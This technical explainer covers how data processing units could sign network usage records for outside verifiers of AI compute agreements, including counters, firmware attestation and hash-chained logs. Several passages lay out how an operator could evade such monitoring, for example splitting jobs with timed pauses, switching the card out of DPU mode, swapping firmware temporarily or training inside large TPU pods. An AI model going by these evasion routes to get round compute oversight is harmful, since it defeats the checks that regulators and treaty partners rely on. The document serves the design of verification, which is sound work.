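# Signed compute usage records from data processing units for outside verifiers

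## What a signed usage record is and whom it would serve

Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised chips (accelerators) in data centres. Each server connects to the network through an adapter, a card that sends and receives data. In some servers the adapter is a data processing unit (DPU), which has its own processor, memory and firmware (built-in software). A DPU could count its server's traffic, write the totals into a short statement called a usage record, and sign it. The signature would let an outsider confirm which device produced the figures and that nobody has altered them since. With enough of these records, an auditor, a regulator or the other side of a treaty might check compliance with limits on computing without seeing a model, its training data or the names of customers.

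Here is an invented record for one adapter and one day:

| Field | Sample value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter identity | DPU-7F3A-0192 | Ties the totals to one physical device on a list of installed adapters |
| Period | 2 December 2026, 00:00 to 24:00 UTC | Fixes the time that the totals cover, so that gaps and overlaps show |
| Bytes sent | 1.05 × 10¹⁵ | Gives the volume of outgoing data |
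| Bytes received | 1.04 × 10¹⁵ | Gives the volume of incoming data |
| Number of peers | 18 | Counts the other devices with which the adapter exchanged traffic |
| Job start and end | 02:10 and 21:40 | Gives the duration of the job |
| Sequence number | 336 | Rises by one with each record, so that a missing record leaves a hole |
| Signature | 9c41…e07b (shortened) | Lets an outsider check the origin of the record and detect any change to it |

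Suppose the adapter's link can carry 400 gigabits per second. The job ran for 19.5 hours, or 70,200 seconds, so the adapter sent an average of about 15 gigabytes (120 gigabits) per second, which is 30% of the link's capacity. A figure above 100% would immediately show that the record was faulty or false. This check would not catch a figure that was too low, which is what a party with something to hide would report.

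The record contains no packets, no addresses and no text. Eighteen peers appear in it only as the number 18.

### The Prover and the Verifier

The Prover is the party that operates the computers and wants to show that it follows a rule. The Verifier is the outside party that checks the claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, takes both terms from computer security. In that paper, the Prover may be a company or, under an international agreement, a government, and the Verifier may be a government body or a third party.

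The Verifier wants evidence that the Prover cannot fake. Full access to the data centre would answer most of the Verifier's questions, but it would also reveal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone with a copy can use to run it), the training data, the code and whatever customers typed. Baker and colleagues note that international verification methods have historically had to avoid such leaks to be politically acceptable.

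One solution would be an inspector whom both sides trust to report only the conclusion. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) doubt that all the major powers would trust any existing body that far, and propose using hardware instead. Their device would combine detailed readings from many chips into a broad claim, such as that a training run stayed below a set amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. A usage record limits disclosure in a similar but cruder way, by giving the Verifier only eight lines about all the traffic that passes through the adapter.

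The Prover and the Verifier distrust each other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires that the Prover cannot smuggle significant amounts of information past the monitoring device, and that the Verifier cannot use the device to extract the Prover's secrets. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) raises a concern about people outside the agreement, because hardware that monitors the largest developers could also be used to surveil individuals who use such hardware for legitimate purposes.

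How hard a Prover will try to cheat depends largely on who is asking for the records. A company that invites an auditor mostly risks its reputation. A state under a treaty might use its intelligence services to tamper with the adapter. Baker and colleagues argue that a method should hold up even against states determined to conceal a violation.

### What the adapter adds, and what a signature proves

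An ordinary network adapter moves data between a server's memory and a cable. The server's operating system controls it, so whoever administers the server can also change what the server's software reports about the traffic. A DPU is closer to a second small computer on the card. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* (2025) covers the use of DPUs alongside the main processor for jobs ranging from data-centre infrastructure to speeding up AI workloads. NVIDIA publishes instructions for running a telemetry service (software that collects readings about a system) on its BlueField DPUs. The counting can therefore happen outside the host server, but it is still under the Prover's control, because the Prover owns the card too.

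The signature is computed from a hash, a short value that a fixed procedure produces from data of any length. If one byte of the data changes, the hash changes, and with a good procedure nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. To sign a record, the device hashes it and combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for AI chips. The chip creates the pair of keys, the Verifier receives the public key before any readings begin, and the chip signs the readings from its internal meters.

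A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed exactly these figures, but not that the figures are correct. If a counter skips half the packets, the record will show half the true total and its signature will still be valid.

The Verifier therefore also needs attestation, which is signed evidence from a device about its identity and the firmware it is running. The device hashes its firmware, signs the hash and sends it, and the Verifier compares it with the hash of a version that both sides have approved. Engineers call this hash a "measurement", though it does not measure traffic. A device certificate is the manufacturer's signed statement that the signing key belongs to a genuine device.

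### Why training shows up on the network

The scale-up network joins the accelerators within a server, a rack or a larger block of machines through very fast direct links, such as Nvidia's NVLink. The scale-out network joins servers or racks through network adapters. A DPU sits on the scale-out network, so NVLink traffic never reaches it. North-south traffic runs between a data centre and the outside world, and east-west traffic runs among the machines inside the data centre.

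Training spread over many chips produces a great deal of east-west traffic because the chips must combine their results at every step. In the most basic arrangement, several groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and work through different portions of the data. After each step, every group has its own gradient, a list giving the direction in which to change each weight. The copies must stay identical, so the groups average their gradients and all apply the result before the next step. This kind of joint exchange is called a collective operation.

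The volumes are easy to estimate. A model with 10 billion weights and two bytes of gradient per weight has a gradient of 20 gigabytes. In a common method, the groups form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it. With *n* groups and a gradient of size *S*, each group sends 2*S*(*n* − 1)/*n* bytes per step, which for this model is almost 40 gigabytes when *n* is large.

A chatbot would have to send customers something like 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to produce 40 gigabytes of traffic, based on Cankaya and colleagues' figure of roughly 200 bytes of packaging around each token. This comparison slightly overstates how well byte counts distinguish training from answering questions, since a large model spread over several servers also causes traffic among them when it answers. But the difference is still large, and O'Gara and colleagues treat fast links between chips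 as essential for training frontier models with current techniques.

### Three rules that a record might help to check

A cap on cluster size would limit how many accelerators a Prover could connect. In one version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip has a cryptographic identity and exchanges data with no more than a permitted number of others. A usage record would not block any connections, but it would give the Verifier a count of an adapter's peers. That count alone would not show the size of the cluster. In the ring above, every member passes data only to its neighbour, so an adapter can have two peers whether the ring has ten machines or ten thousand. O'Gara and colleagues make a related point that adapters and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. To estimate the size of a cluster, the Verifier would have to gather the records of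 all the adapters that worked on the same job, which would require a job label that the sample record lacks.

A compute threshold requires a developer to report a training run, or to meet further obligations, once the run passes a certain number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties above 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required reports above 10²⁶ until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these regimes rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

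An adapter does not count arithmetic operations, but it could help establish an upper limit on them. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators, each limited to 10¹⁵ operations per second (about the peak of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic), can perform at most 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in ten days, just under the European threshold. Signed start and end times from every adapter in the cluster would support that claim without any knowledge of the model. However, the same chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which raises the limit to 1.7 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. A Prover could also exceed the threshold by continuing to train the same model in another job.

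Compute accounting closes the gap between jobs by checking that all declared jobs add up to the total capacity of the known chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a process in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the Verifier test the registry, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Usage records could be entries in such a registry.

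A ban on joining declared clusters would keep several permitted clusters from working as one large forbidden one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very little bandwidth to the outside, enough to send the text of answers but not gradients. Ansari reports a proposal to limit communication outside an authorised group of chips to 1 gigabyte per second. The invented adapter above averaged fifteen times that rate, but its record does not separate peers inside the group from peers outside, so it cannot show whether the limit was exceeded. The Verifier would need that split, or adapters placed at the group's boundary.

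Byte counts probably suit this rule best, but technical progress also threatens it most directly. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari also found no published analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop frontier training without hindering other scientific computing.

### Where the idea comes from

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that firmware on AI chips save and hash snapshots of a model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors would later examine the logs of a sample of chips and test whether the declared training run could have produced those logs. According to Ansari, the protocols for that test were still immature.

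In 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues looked at records that cloud providers already keep. Providers log chip-hours, network layout, power draw and bandwidth for billing and fraud detection, and a regulator could ask for those logs. Ansari rates this approach as deployable now but says its main limit is that each provider's logs cover only its own service, so they miss companies that own their data centres. The logs are also only as trustworthy as the provider, which may be enough for a domestic regulator but would hardly satisfy a rival state.

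In 2025, researchers began looking to the network for evidence. Baker and colleagues proposed six possible layers of verification, one of which uses network taps, separate devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Scher and Thiergart singled out bandwidth limits as an especially promising way to tell kinds of work apart. O'Gara and colleagues included network cards and switches in the hardware that could support such rules.

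None of this amounts to a DPU that signs totals, and the nearest published designs work differently. The device of Cankaya and colleagues sits on the north-south boundary and hashes the traffic itself, so that the Verifier can later demand the data behind a hash. Cankaya and colleagues also tried to avoid any processor that both sides must trust, because they think such trust is very hard to establish. A usage record from a DPU depends on that trust. Petrie and colleagues propose a processor that does sign claims, but it sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and has access to the instructions and data that go in and out, so it could support claims about the computation that a network adapter cannot.

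*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) monitors the electric current that a graphics processor draws instead of the network. Its recordings cover 23.4 hours of idling, training and answering queries. A model fitted only to the permitted work (idling and answering) flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained forbidden training, including training that five evasion strategies were meant to disguise. The monitor could miss later training if the operator secretly trained during the initial recording of permitted work, a weakness that any signed record shares in some form.

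No company or government is publicly known to use DPUs to sign usage totals for an outside Verifier, and no design for exactly that appears to have been published. The wider field is also young. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies they discuss. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, still judged the technical tools unready for deployment in December 2026. Martin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States, cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, to run its Fleet Intelligence software. The aim is to catch chips that smugglers have diverted rather than to verify how chips are used, and a chip in its proper location can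 still do work that a treaty forbids.

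## What the adapter can count and what never passes through it

Accelerators in different servers usually exchange gradients by remote direct memory access (RDMA). One adapter reads a block of data from memory, splits it into packets and sends them, and the receiving adapter writes the contents directly into memory on its side. The two operating systems set up the transfer but do not handle the packets, so inside the server only the adapter can count them.

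### From a memory transfer to a number

Suppose a server sends a 4,194,304-byte piece of a gradient over Ethernet. The adapter sends it as 1,024 packets, each with 4,096 bytes of data. Each packet also carries about 62 bytes of addresses, control fields and checksums, so roughly 4.26 million bytes cross the port, 1.5% more than the piece of the gradient. Circuits in the port keep running totals of the packets and bytes that pass through it.

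An adapter counts traffic at several points, and the totals differ. According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Telemetry Service Guide*, the physical port's count of received bytes includes the Ethernet header and checksum. Each virtual port (the connection that the card offers to the host or to one virtual machine) has its own counters. The ordinary byte counters leave out RDMA, which has separate ones, so a usage record based on them would make a server look almost idle during a training run. Another pair of counters uses units of four bytes, so a program that read them as bytes would report a quarter of the true volume.

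The Prover and the Verifier would therefore have to agree on which counter to use. The physical port's counter is the natural choice for a record about the whole adapter, because it counts everything that leaves on the cable.

The card can count traffic without its processor touching each packet. BlueField is what *A Survey on Heterogeneous Computing Using SmartNICs and Emerging Data Processing Units* calls an off-path device, meaning that its processor cores sit outside the direct path of traffic. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* explains that software on the card can examine the first packet of a new flow and install a rule that lets a hardware switch on the card forward the rest. The hardware counts at full speed, and the processor only has to read the totals.

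Other vendors' adapters keep similar counts. AMD's *List of Available AINIC Metrics* includes bytes and packets at the port, with separate totals for all traffic and for traffic that arrived intact. AMD supports these metrics on its Pollara 400 adapter. For RDMA, the list includes packets but not bytes, so the volume of RDMA traffic alone would have to be estimated. AMD's software for reading the metrics runs on the server or in a virtual machine, whereas NVIDIA's can run on the card.

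### From the counter to an exported reading

NVIDIA's BlueField software image includes a telemetry service that starts when the card boots. Small modules read the counters at a set interval, one second in NVIDIA's sample configuration. For short diagnostic sessions, the service can take 10,000 samples per second, but by default only for 30 seconds because of the volume of data.

The service can export its readings in several ways. A monitoring system called Prometheus can collect them as text, or the service can push them out through OpenTelemetry (a common standard for such data) or Fluent Bit (a program that forwards logs). Here are two invented readings in the Prometheus style, taken at the start and end of 2 December 2026:

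```
port_xmit_bytes{source="server-12", port="1"} 7300000000000000 1796169600000
port_xmit_bytes{source="server-12", port="1"} 8350000000000000 1796256000000
```

Each line ends with the running total, followed by the time in milliseconds since 1970. Subtracting the first total from the second gives 1.05 × 10¹⁵ bytes, the figure for bytes sent in the sample record. The card still needs a program to do this subtraction and pass the result on for signing, but it would be simple to write.

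The existing exports suit an operator who trusts its own equipment. NVIDIA lets the operator leave out ports or counters, and label an adapter with terms such as "compute" or "storage" by editing a text file. When the service cannot collect certain counters, it writes −1. The operator can change that value to 0, which could then mean either an idle port or a missing reading. Some exports can use TLS, the encryption that protects web traffic, to protect readings on their way to the collector, but a third party could not use it to check a stored reading later.

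The service can also pass on NetFlow data, but an application has to supply it. Each NetFlow entry describes one flow of packets, typically with its addresses, byte count and times. These entries are closer to a usage record than port totals are, but they also identify both ends of every flow.

### Counts, peers and jobs

Only some fields of a usage record come straight from a counter:

| Field | Where it could come from | What else it needs |
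|---|---|---|
| Bytes and packets | Port counters, read at the start and end of the period | An agreed counter and a rule for resets |
| Number of peers | A table of connections | A list of every peer during the period |
| Job start and end | The Prover's declaration, or a rule about traffic | A definition of a job |
| Period | A clock on the card | A time source that all the adapters share |

A port counter does not record who sent each packet, so counting peers takes memory. NVIDIA's *DOCA Flow Connection Tracking* describes a table that could supply the data for that count. Each row holds one connection, identified by its source and destination addresses and port numbers, and its protocol. The card can count traffic separately in each direction, and software can collect the final statistics when a connection ends.

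Counting the table's rows can overcount peers, because each connection has its own row. If an adapter keeps 32 connections open to each of 18 others, the table has 576 rows, but the record should give 18. The software also removes connections that have been idle for a set time. A peer that resumes traffic after that gets a new row, so a record program would need to keep its own list of addresses for the whole period. It could not rely on occasional passes through the table, because NVIDIA does not guarantee that a pass will include connections that start while it is running.

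NVIDIA designed the table for TCP and UDP, the two main protocols for carrying data over the internet, when the traffic isn't encapsulated in another packet. RDMA over Ethernet commonly travels inside UDP, so the table could in principle track it. Native InfiniBand, another network common in AI clusters, uses its own addresses and would need a different table. Address translation can make many machines look like one peer, and a server with eight adapters can look like eight.

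Per-connection counters also start late, missing the packets that cause the software to create the connection's row. A user reported this in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Initialization of Hardwarecounters or Recirculation of packets for Flow Connection Tracking*. The reply confirmed that the counters always start at zero and that software cannot preset them, and suggested counting the first packets in software and adding the two figures. The missing bytes hardly matter in a 40-gigabyte transfer, but a peer that sends a single packet could appear with a count of zero, so a record program should not rely on the byte counters alone to identify peers.

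The start and end of a job are harder to determine, because they depend on what the parties mean by a job. An ordinary packet carries no job number. The Prover could take the times from its scheduler, the program that assigns work to servers, but then the signed record would contain the Prover's own statement about its jobs. Alternatively, the parties could agree that a job starts when the adapter's traffic rises above a set rate and ends when it has stayed below that rate for a set time, the idle limit. If a hardware fault stops a training run for 20 minutes, the record shows two jobs with an idle limit of 10 minutes, but one with a limit of 30 minutes. A Prover that knew the idle limit could pause on purpose to split a long run, or send meaningless traffic to join two short ones.

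Fixed periods avoid some of this, because a daily total covers all the traffic however the Prover divides its work. Compute accounting could use such totals directly, but a compute threshold applies to a particular training run and still needs job boundaries. It is probably most workable for the Prover to declare each job as a list of adapters with a start and an end time, with daily totals that also cover the hours it says were idle. The sample record combines byte totals for 24 hours with a job of 19.5 hours, so the average of 15 gigabytes per second is correct only if the adapter sent nothing outside the job.

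### Errors that need no cheating

When a network loses packets, RDMA senders transmit them again, sometimes along with others that had arrived. The sending port counts every copy. If retransmissions made up 1% of the sample day's traffic, they would add about 10 terabytes to the bytes sent. NVIDIA provides counters for duplicate requests, out-of-sequence packets and timeouts, but these count packets or events rather than repeated bytes. A record could therefore show that a day had many retransmissions, but a verifier could not use it to subtract the repeated bytes exactly. Retransmissions also mean that the bytes one adapter sends will not quite match the bytes its peers receive.

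Overflow is easy to avoid with 64-bit counters. On a link of 400 gigabits per second, a 32-bit byte counter would overflow and restart from zero in less than a tenth of a second, and a program that reads it once a second could not tell how many times that had happened. A 64-bit counter would last almost 12 years. NVIDIA specifies 64 bits for its port packet counters, and a Verifier would want the same for bytes.

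Resets are more of a nuisance, because a counter normally starts again from zero after a power cycle and loses whatever it counted since the last reading. On the same link, that is at most 50 gigabytes with one reading per second, but it could be most of the day's traffic with one reading per day. Other software can also cause resets. One of NVIDIA's own modules, which measures the performance of the card's processor, repeatedly resets a set of counters for activity inside the chip. Those are not the port totals, but a record program should still read often, add up the differences and report every restart.

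Clocks introduce a smaller error into daily totals. At 15 gigabytes per second, a clock that is wrong by a minute moves 900 gigabytes from one day to the next, less than 0.1% of the sample total. But an error of a minute would be too large for matching bursts of traffic on two adapters. Synchronising the clocks over the network would help if the Verifier has reason to trust the time source. Even with perfect clocks, a reading may be slightly old, because some of NVIDIA's hardware counters can return the same value twice within a refresh period. The service can record when the firmware sampled its diagnostic counters, but it does not do so by default.

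### Shared adapters and shared servers

When a cloud provider divides one server among several customers (tenants), the adapter appears as several virtual adapters, each with its own counters, and each virtual machine gets one or more of them. NVIDIA does not expose the physical port's counters to virtual machines, and AMD limits a virtual machine to the statistics of its own virtual adapter.

The provider can produce a record for each tenant, but the tenants' totals may not add up to the total for the port. When two virtual machines on the same server exchange data through the card's switch, their virtual ports count it but the physical port does not. The physical port also carries traffic from the card's own processor, such as the telemetry, which belongs to no tenant. A Verifier that wants complete coverage needs both the tenant totals and the port total.

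Separating two jobs run by the same tenant requires finer counters. *rdma-statistic* (Zhang, Alfasi and Ostrovsky, 2019) documents a Linux tool that assigns counters to queue pairs, the matched send and receive queues at each end of an RDMA connection. The tool can automatically assign the same counter to all new queue pairs of a running program. But the host's operating system determines which program owns a queue pair, so splitting traffic this way makes the evidence depend on the host again.

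The opposite problem arises when one job uses many adapters. A server with eight accelerators often has an adapter for each, so a job on 1,000 such servers would produce 8,000 records a day. Adding them up requires a complete list of the adapters and a job label, which the sample record lacks. Bytes sent and bytes received should also have separate totals, because a byte that travels between two of these adapters appears once in each total.

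### Who can change the card's settings

BlueField's operating mode determines whether the host can interfere with the counting. In NIC mode the card behaves like an ordinary adapter, and on the BlueField-3 model its Arm processor cores are inactive. In DPU mode those cores run their own operating system and control the network functions. According to NVIDIA, however, an administrator on the host can still, by default, switch the card from DPU mode to NIC mode with a single command. After the next reset, the cores would be off and any program on them that was writing usage records would stop.

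The operator can lock that command, or go further and choose the restricted-host mode, which NVIDIA calls zero trust. In this mode the host cannot change the card's mode at all. NVIDIA's *mlxprivhost*, the guide to the tool that sets the restrictions, lists what else they can prevent:

- The host cannot make itself the owner of the network port.
- The host cannot read the physical port's counters.
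- The host cannot use the tracer, a debugging function.
- The host cannot reach the registers of the card's processor through an interface called RShim.
- The host cannot freely install new firmware on the card.

The limits on firmware and RShim matter most for a usage record because they block two ways that someone with full control of the server could alter the counting program. Hiding the counters from the host keeps one tenant from watching other tenants' traffic, but it does not make the counts more accurate.

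Several of these restrictions have separate switches, so a Verifier told only that the host is "restricted" would not know which ones apply. Only the card's own Arm processor can impose the full set with this tool, and the operator can lift it from the same processor with one short command. NVIDIA expects the data centre's administrator to control the card in this mode. This suits a cloud provider that distrusts its tenants, but under an agreement on AI the provider may itself be the Prover. Restricted-host mode would then protect the record from a tenant or an intruder on the server, but the Prover would still control it.

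### Traffic on the scale-up network

Even an adapter that reports accurately counts only the traffic that reaches it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that a tap at one level of a network captures the traffic that crosses that level and misses whatever stays below it. The same applies to adapters.

Nvidia's NVL72 racks join 72 accelerators by copper NVLink cables, and Cankaya expects a successor that joins 576. As these groups grow, more communication that used to cross the scale-out network can stay inside a rack. Nvidia's telemetry service can collect NVLink readings through the company's GPU management software, but only on a host that contains GPUs. The readings would therefore come from the server, which the DPU was supposed to replace as the source of evidence. Tapping the copper links instead would be difficult because the makers of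 switches or signal repeaters would have to change their chips, and Cankaya estimates at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture such devices.

The gap is largest in Google's data centres. A pod of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, can connect more than 9,000 accelerators on its internal network, and Cankaya observes that a frontier training run could finish inside one without its traffic crossing a tap on the scale-out network. As a rough calculation, if each of 9,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that, the pod reaches the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 32 days. A rack of 72 such chips would need about 11 years, so for the largest training runs a pod is a much more serious gap than a single rack.

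Some traffic would still cross the pod's boundary, because the training data has to come from storage and the operator will want to save copies of the model during training. But 15 trillion tokens of text at four bytes each make 60 terabytes, and loading them over 32 days takes only about 22 megabytes per second for the whole pod. The single adapter in the sample record averages almost 700 times that rate. Without measuring points inside the pod, Cankaya would fall back on the storage network and north-south traffic.

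### Work without traffic, and traffic on other adapters

A server can also compute while sending almost nothing over the network, for example when it trains a small model on data from its own disks. A thousand servers could each run a copy of a model to write training text for another model, and only the text would cross the network. Low traffic through the adapter is therefore poor evidence that the accelerators are idle, which is a serious problem for compute accounting. An electrical current monitor such as Kimpson's could help, since accelerators draw power whether or not they communicate.

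The remaining gap is traffic through an adapter that produces no records, which can occur even if no card is hidden. NVIDIA sells BlueField adapters called SuperNICs, mainly for communication between accelerators, and a server may use these for gradients while a DPU handles storage and outside connections. NVIDIA ships the SuperNICs in NIC mode. In this mode, the counters on a BlueField-3 SuperNIC work, but the processor that could read them independently of the host is inactive. The operator can switch the card to DPU mode, but it then uses more power and loses some network performance. Unless the agreement requires that switch, the DPU's records could be accurate and still omit all the gradient traffic.

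A Prover could also install an extra adapter, use a server's management port or carry disks out of the building. Cankaya argues that a Verifier must place a measuring point on every path it cares about, and that this is easier where the compute, storage and outside networks have separate cables. Some data centres separate these networks and others run several over the same switches, so a list of adapters that is complete for one data centre may be wrong for another.

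## How a record is signed and tied to genuine firmware

Usage records come from programs on cards that the Prover owns. Even if the records cover every adapter in a data centre, the Verifier has to know that an approved program wrote them and that none are missing. DPUs can already show which firmware they run, because data-centre operators want to detect tampering with their own cards. NVIDIA documents the process step by step for BlueField-3.

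### From a secret in the chip to a signing key

The card starts by running code in read-only memory, which nobody can change. NVIDIA calls this code the root of trust, meaning that every later signature from the card depends on it. This code checks the signature on the next piece of code before running it, and each later piece goes through a similar check. If a check fails, the card stops or enters a special state. This procedure, called secure boot, prevents unsigned firmware from running, but it does not show an outsider which of the many signed versions is running.

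A scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) solves this by making the card's keys depend on its firmware. In a typical design, each chip holds a secret number, *s*₀, that ordinary software cannot read. When the device starts, it hashes the first piece of firmware that an update could change, *f*, and combines the hash with the secret:

*s*₁ = H(*s*₀, H(*f*))

The hardware then locks *s*₀ until the next restart, and the firmware uses *s*₁ to generate a key pair. The device can repeat this step for each later layer of code. Changing the firmware changes *s*₁ and therefore the keys, so only that chip running that code can sign with the expected key.

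The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre hardware, notes in a draft specification that changing the firmware makes the old certificate useless. Restoring the old firmware brings back the old key, and the certificate works again. A Prover could therefore run different firmware over a weekend and have the approved key back on Monday. A log that must have no gaps would reveal the change, which the key alone would not.

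The Verifier also needs evidence that the key belongs to a genuine card. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the card has a chain of six certificates, L1 to L6. In such a chain, the holder of each key signs the certificate for the next key. L1 to L3 come with the card's software image, and the factory writes L4 into write-protected memory. The card generates L5 and L6 each time it starts. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, while L6 contains a hash of the firmware that runs after that. The card signs its measurements with the private key for L6.

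The card keeps the L5 and L6 certificates in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so anyone who wants to check a signature a year later would have to save both certificates along with the signed data.

### The challenge and the reference values

The Verifier has to ask for a fresh signature, because otherwise the Prover could send an old answer from a time when the card ran approved firmware. BlueField-3 uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry association DMTF. In the procedure that NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes, the exchange goes like this:

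1. The Verifier chooses a random 32-byte number, called a nonce, and sends it to the card's management controller with a list of the measurements it wants.
2. The card signs the measurements together with the nonce.
3. The Verifier checks the certificate chain, the signature and the nonce.
4. The Verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects.

NVIDIA's sample request logs in to the management controller with the administrator password. A Prover is unlikely to give a treaty partner that password, so it would probably relay the partner's requests itself. The Prover could delay or refuse them, but it could not forge an answer without the private key for L6.

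The manufacturer supplies the expected values in a format called CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing the format. Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues (2026) published the twelfth draft of *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* on 1 November, when it was in its working group's last round of comments. NVIDIA already uses the format.

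NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* gives the full list of what the card signs:

| Entry | Signed value | Reference value in CoRIM file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of the measurement format | Yes |
| 2 | Hash of the security controller's firmware | Yes |
| 3 | Hash of the network firmware | Yes |
| 4 | Hash of the Arm processor's firmware | Yes |
| 5–6 | Hashes of rollback counters | No |
| 7–10 | Hashes of security settings | No |
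| 11 | Manufacturer and model identifiers | Yes |

None of the eleven entries is a usage counter. The rollback counters stop anyone from reinstalling old firmware with known flaws, and the card signs only a hash of those counters.

Entries 5 to 10 describe the individual card, so a Verifier would have to record them when the card is installed and check for changes later. A new hash would show that something had changed, but not which setting. Their descriptions do not mention the operating mode, so a Verifier could not rely on these entries to confirm that the card was in restricted-host mode.

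### What is known about BlueField-4

NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists secure boot, a hardware root of trust and SPDM attestation for BlueField-4, but not the values that the card signs. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* includes BlueField-3 and ConnectX-9 among its supported devices, but not BlueField-4. ConnectX-9 supplies BlueField-4's networking, and NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes the same six-level certificate chain as for BlueField-3. BlueField-4 probably works similarly, but the public documentation doesn't establish whether it signs any usage counter.

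In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 servers, dedicated links connect BlueField-4 to the ConnectX-9 SuperNICs. NVIDIA says that the DPU can configure and monitor the SuperNICs without relying on the host, under an architecture called Astra. This feature could matter more for usage records, because the SuperNICs carry gradient traffic that would otherwise be missing from the DPU's records. One program on the DPU could perhaps collect totals for both north-south and east-west traffic. The SuperNICs would still do the counting, so the Verifier would need attestation from them as well.

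### The gap between genuine firmware and a signed count

A BlueField-3 would sign the same values after a day of training as after a day of idling, except for the nonce. To produce a usage record, the firmware would also have to read the counters, total them and sign the result. No documented BlueField firmware does this.

The two kinds of evidence also need different checks. The Verifier can compare a firmware hash with the correct value published by the manufacturer, but no one can publish a correct value for the number of bytes on a given day. The Verifier can accept that number only if it trusts the code that produced it, so the card must attest to that code too.

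NVIDIA's telemetry service currently runs as ordinary software on the card's Arm cores. The list of measurements has an entry for the Arm firmware but none for the operating system or programs the operator installs. As far as the documentation shows, a Prover could alter the telemetry program without changing any signed value. To prevent this, NVIDIA could put the counting program into the measured firmware, or the card could measure the program separately before starting it.

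The program also needs a key to sign its records. NVIDIA describes the L6 key as signing only measurements. Following the pattern of DICE, the card could derive a separate record key from its current secret and the hash of the counting program, then use the L6 key to sign a certificate, L7, for the record key. If the Prover edited the program, the card would derive a different record key, and the new L7 would contain a hash that the Verifier had not approved. This would tie every record to a program, whereas a challenge gives little evidence about what ran at other times. A legitimate update would also change the record key, so the first record after an update would need to continue the old log under the new certificate.

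Finally, the program needs a small amount of memory that survives a restart and that the Prover cannot set back to an earlier state. BlueField-3's firmware TPM (trusted platform module), which runs in a protected area of the Arm processor, comes close to providing this. A TPM can sign data, keep counters that only increase, and extend a register by hashing its old value together with new data. The card also has 4 megabytes of storage protected against replay, so nobody can pass off an old copy as the current contents.

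However, NVIDIA's *fTPM over OP-TEE* warns that the feature carries a development signature and is only for testing. The fTPM is also the only program that BlueField-3 supports in the protected area, so another company could not simply add a counting program beside it. Writes to the protected storage pass through the card's ordinary operating system, which could block them. The counting program should therefore stop signing when a write fails, so the Verifier sees a gap.

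These additions would make the signature meaningful only if the Prover can neither get its own firmware approved nor open the card and change its circuits.

### Building the log

A record for one adapter and one minute could have this format:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Adapter number | 8 |
| Number of restarts | 4 |
| Sequence number | 8 |
| Start of the period | 8 |
| Length of the period | 4 |
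| Bytes sent | 8 |
| Bytes received | 8 |
| Number of peers | 4 |
| Warning flags | 4 |
| Hash of the previous record | 48 |
| Signature | 96 |
| Total | 200 |

The warning flags mark counter resets and failed readings, so that a failure never looks like zero traffic. The format leaves out job times, which the Prover would declare separately. The program would also have to sign a daily count of different peers, because the per-minute counts don't show whether the peers change. An adapter with 18 peers in every minute of an hour could have had the same 18 throughout or as many as 1,080 different ones.

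Each record contains the hash of the record before it, which makes the log a hash chain. The latest hash depends on every earlier record, so its 48 bytes are enough to fix the whole history. If the Prover changes a byte in record 699, that record's hash no longer matches the one in record 700. Deleting record 699 makes the sequence numbers jump from 698 to 700, and sending an old record again repeats a sequence number. Signatures and sequence numbers would expose all three kinds of tampering even without the chain.

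The card can therefore commit to its history by publishing the latest hash regularly, for example once an hour. A commitment is a short value that fixes data now so that someone can check it later. Without regular publication, the Prover could delete the last three hours of the log and claim that the card had failed, because the shortened chain would still look valid. With hourly publication, the Prover would have to explain each missing hash as soon as it was due. If several states are Verifiers, they should all receive the same hashes and compare them. Otherwise, a Prover that had produced two versions of the log could show different versions to different states.

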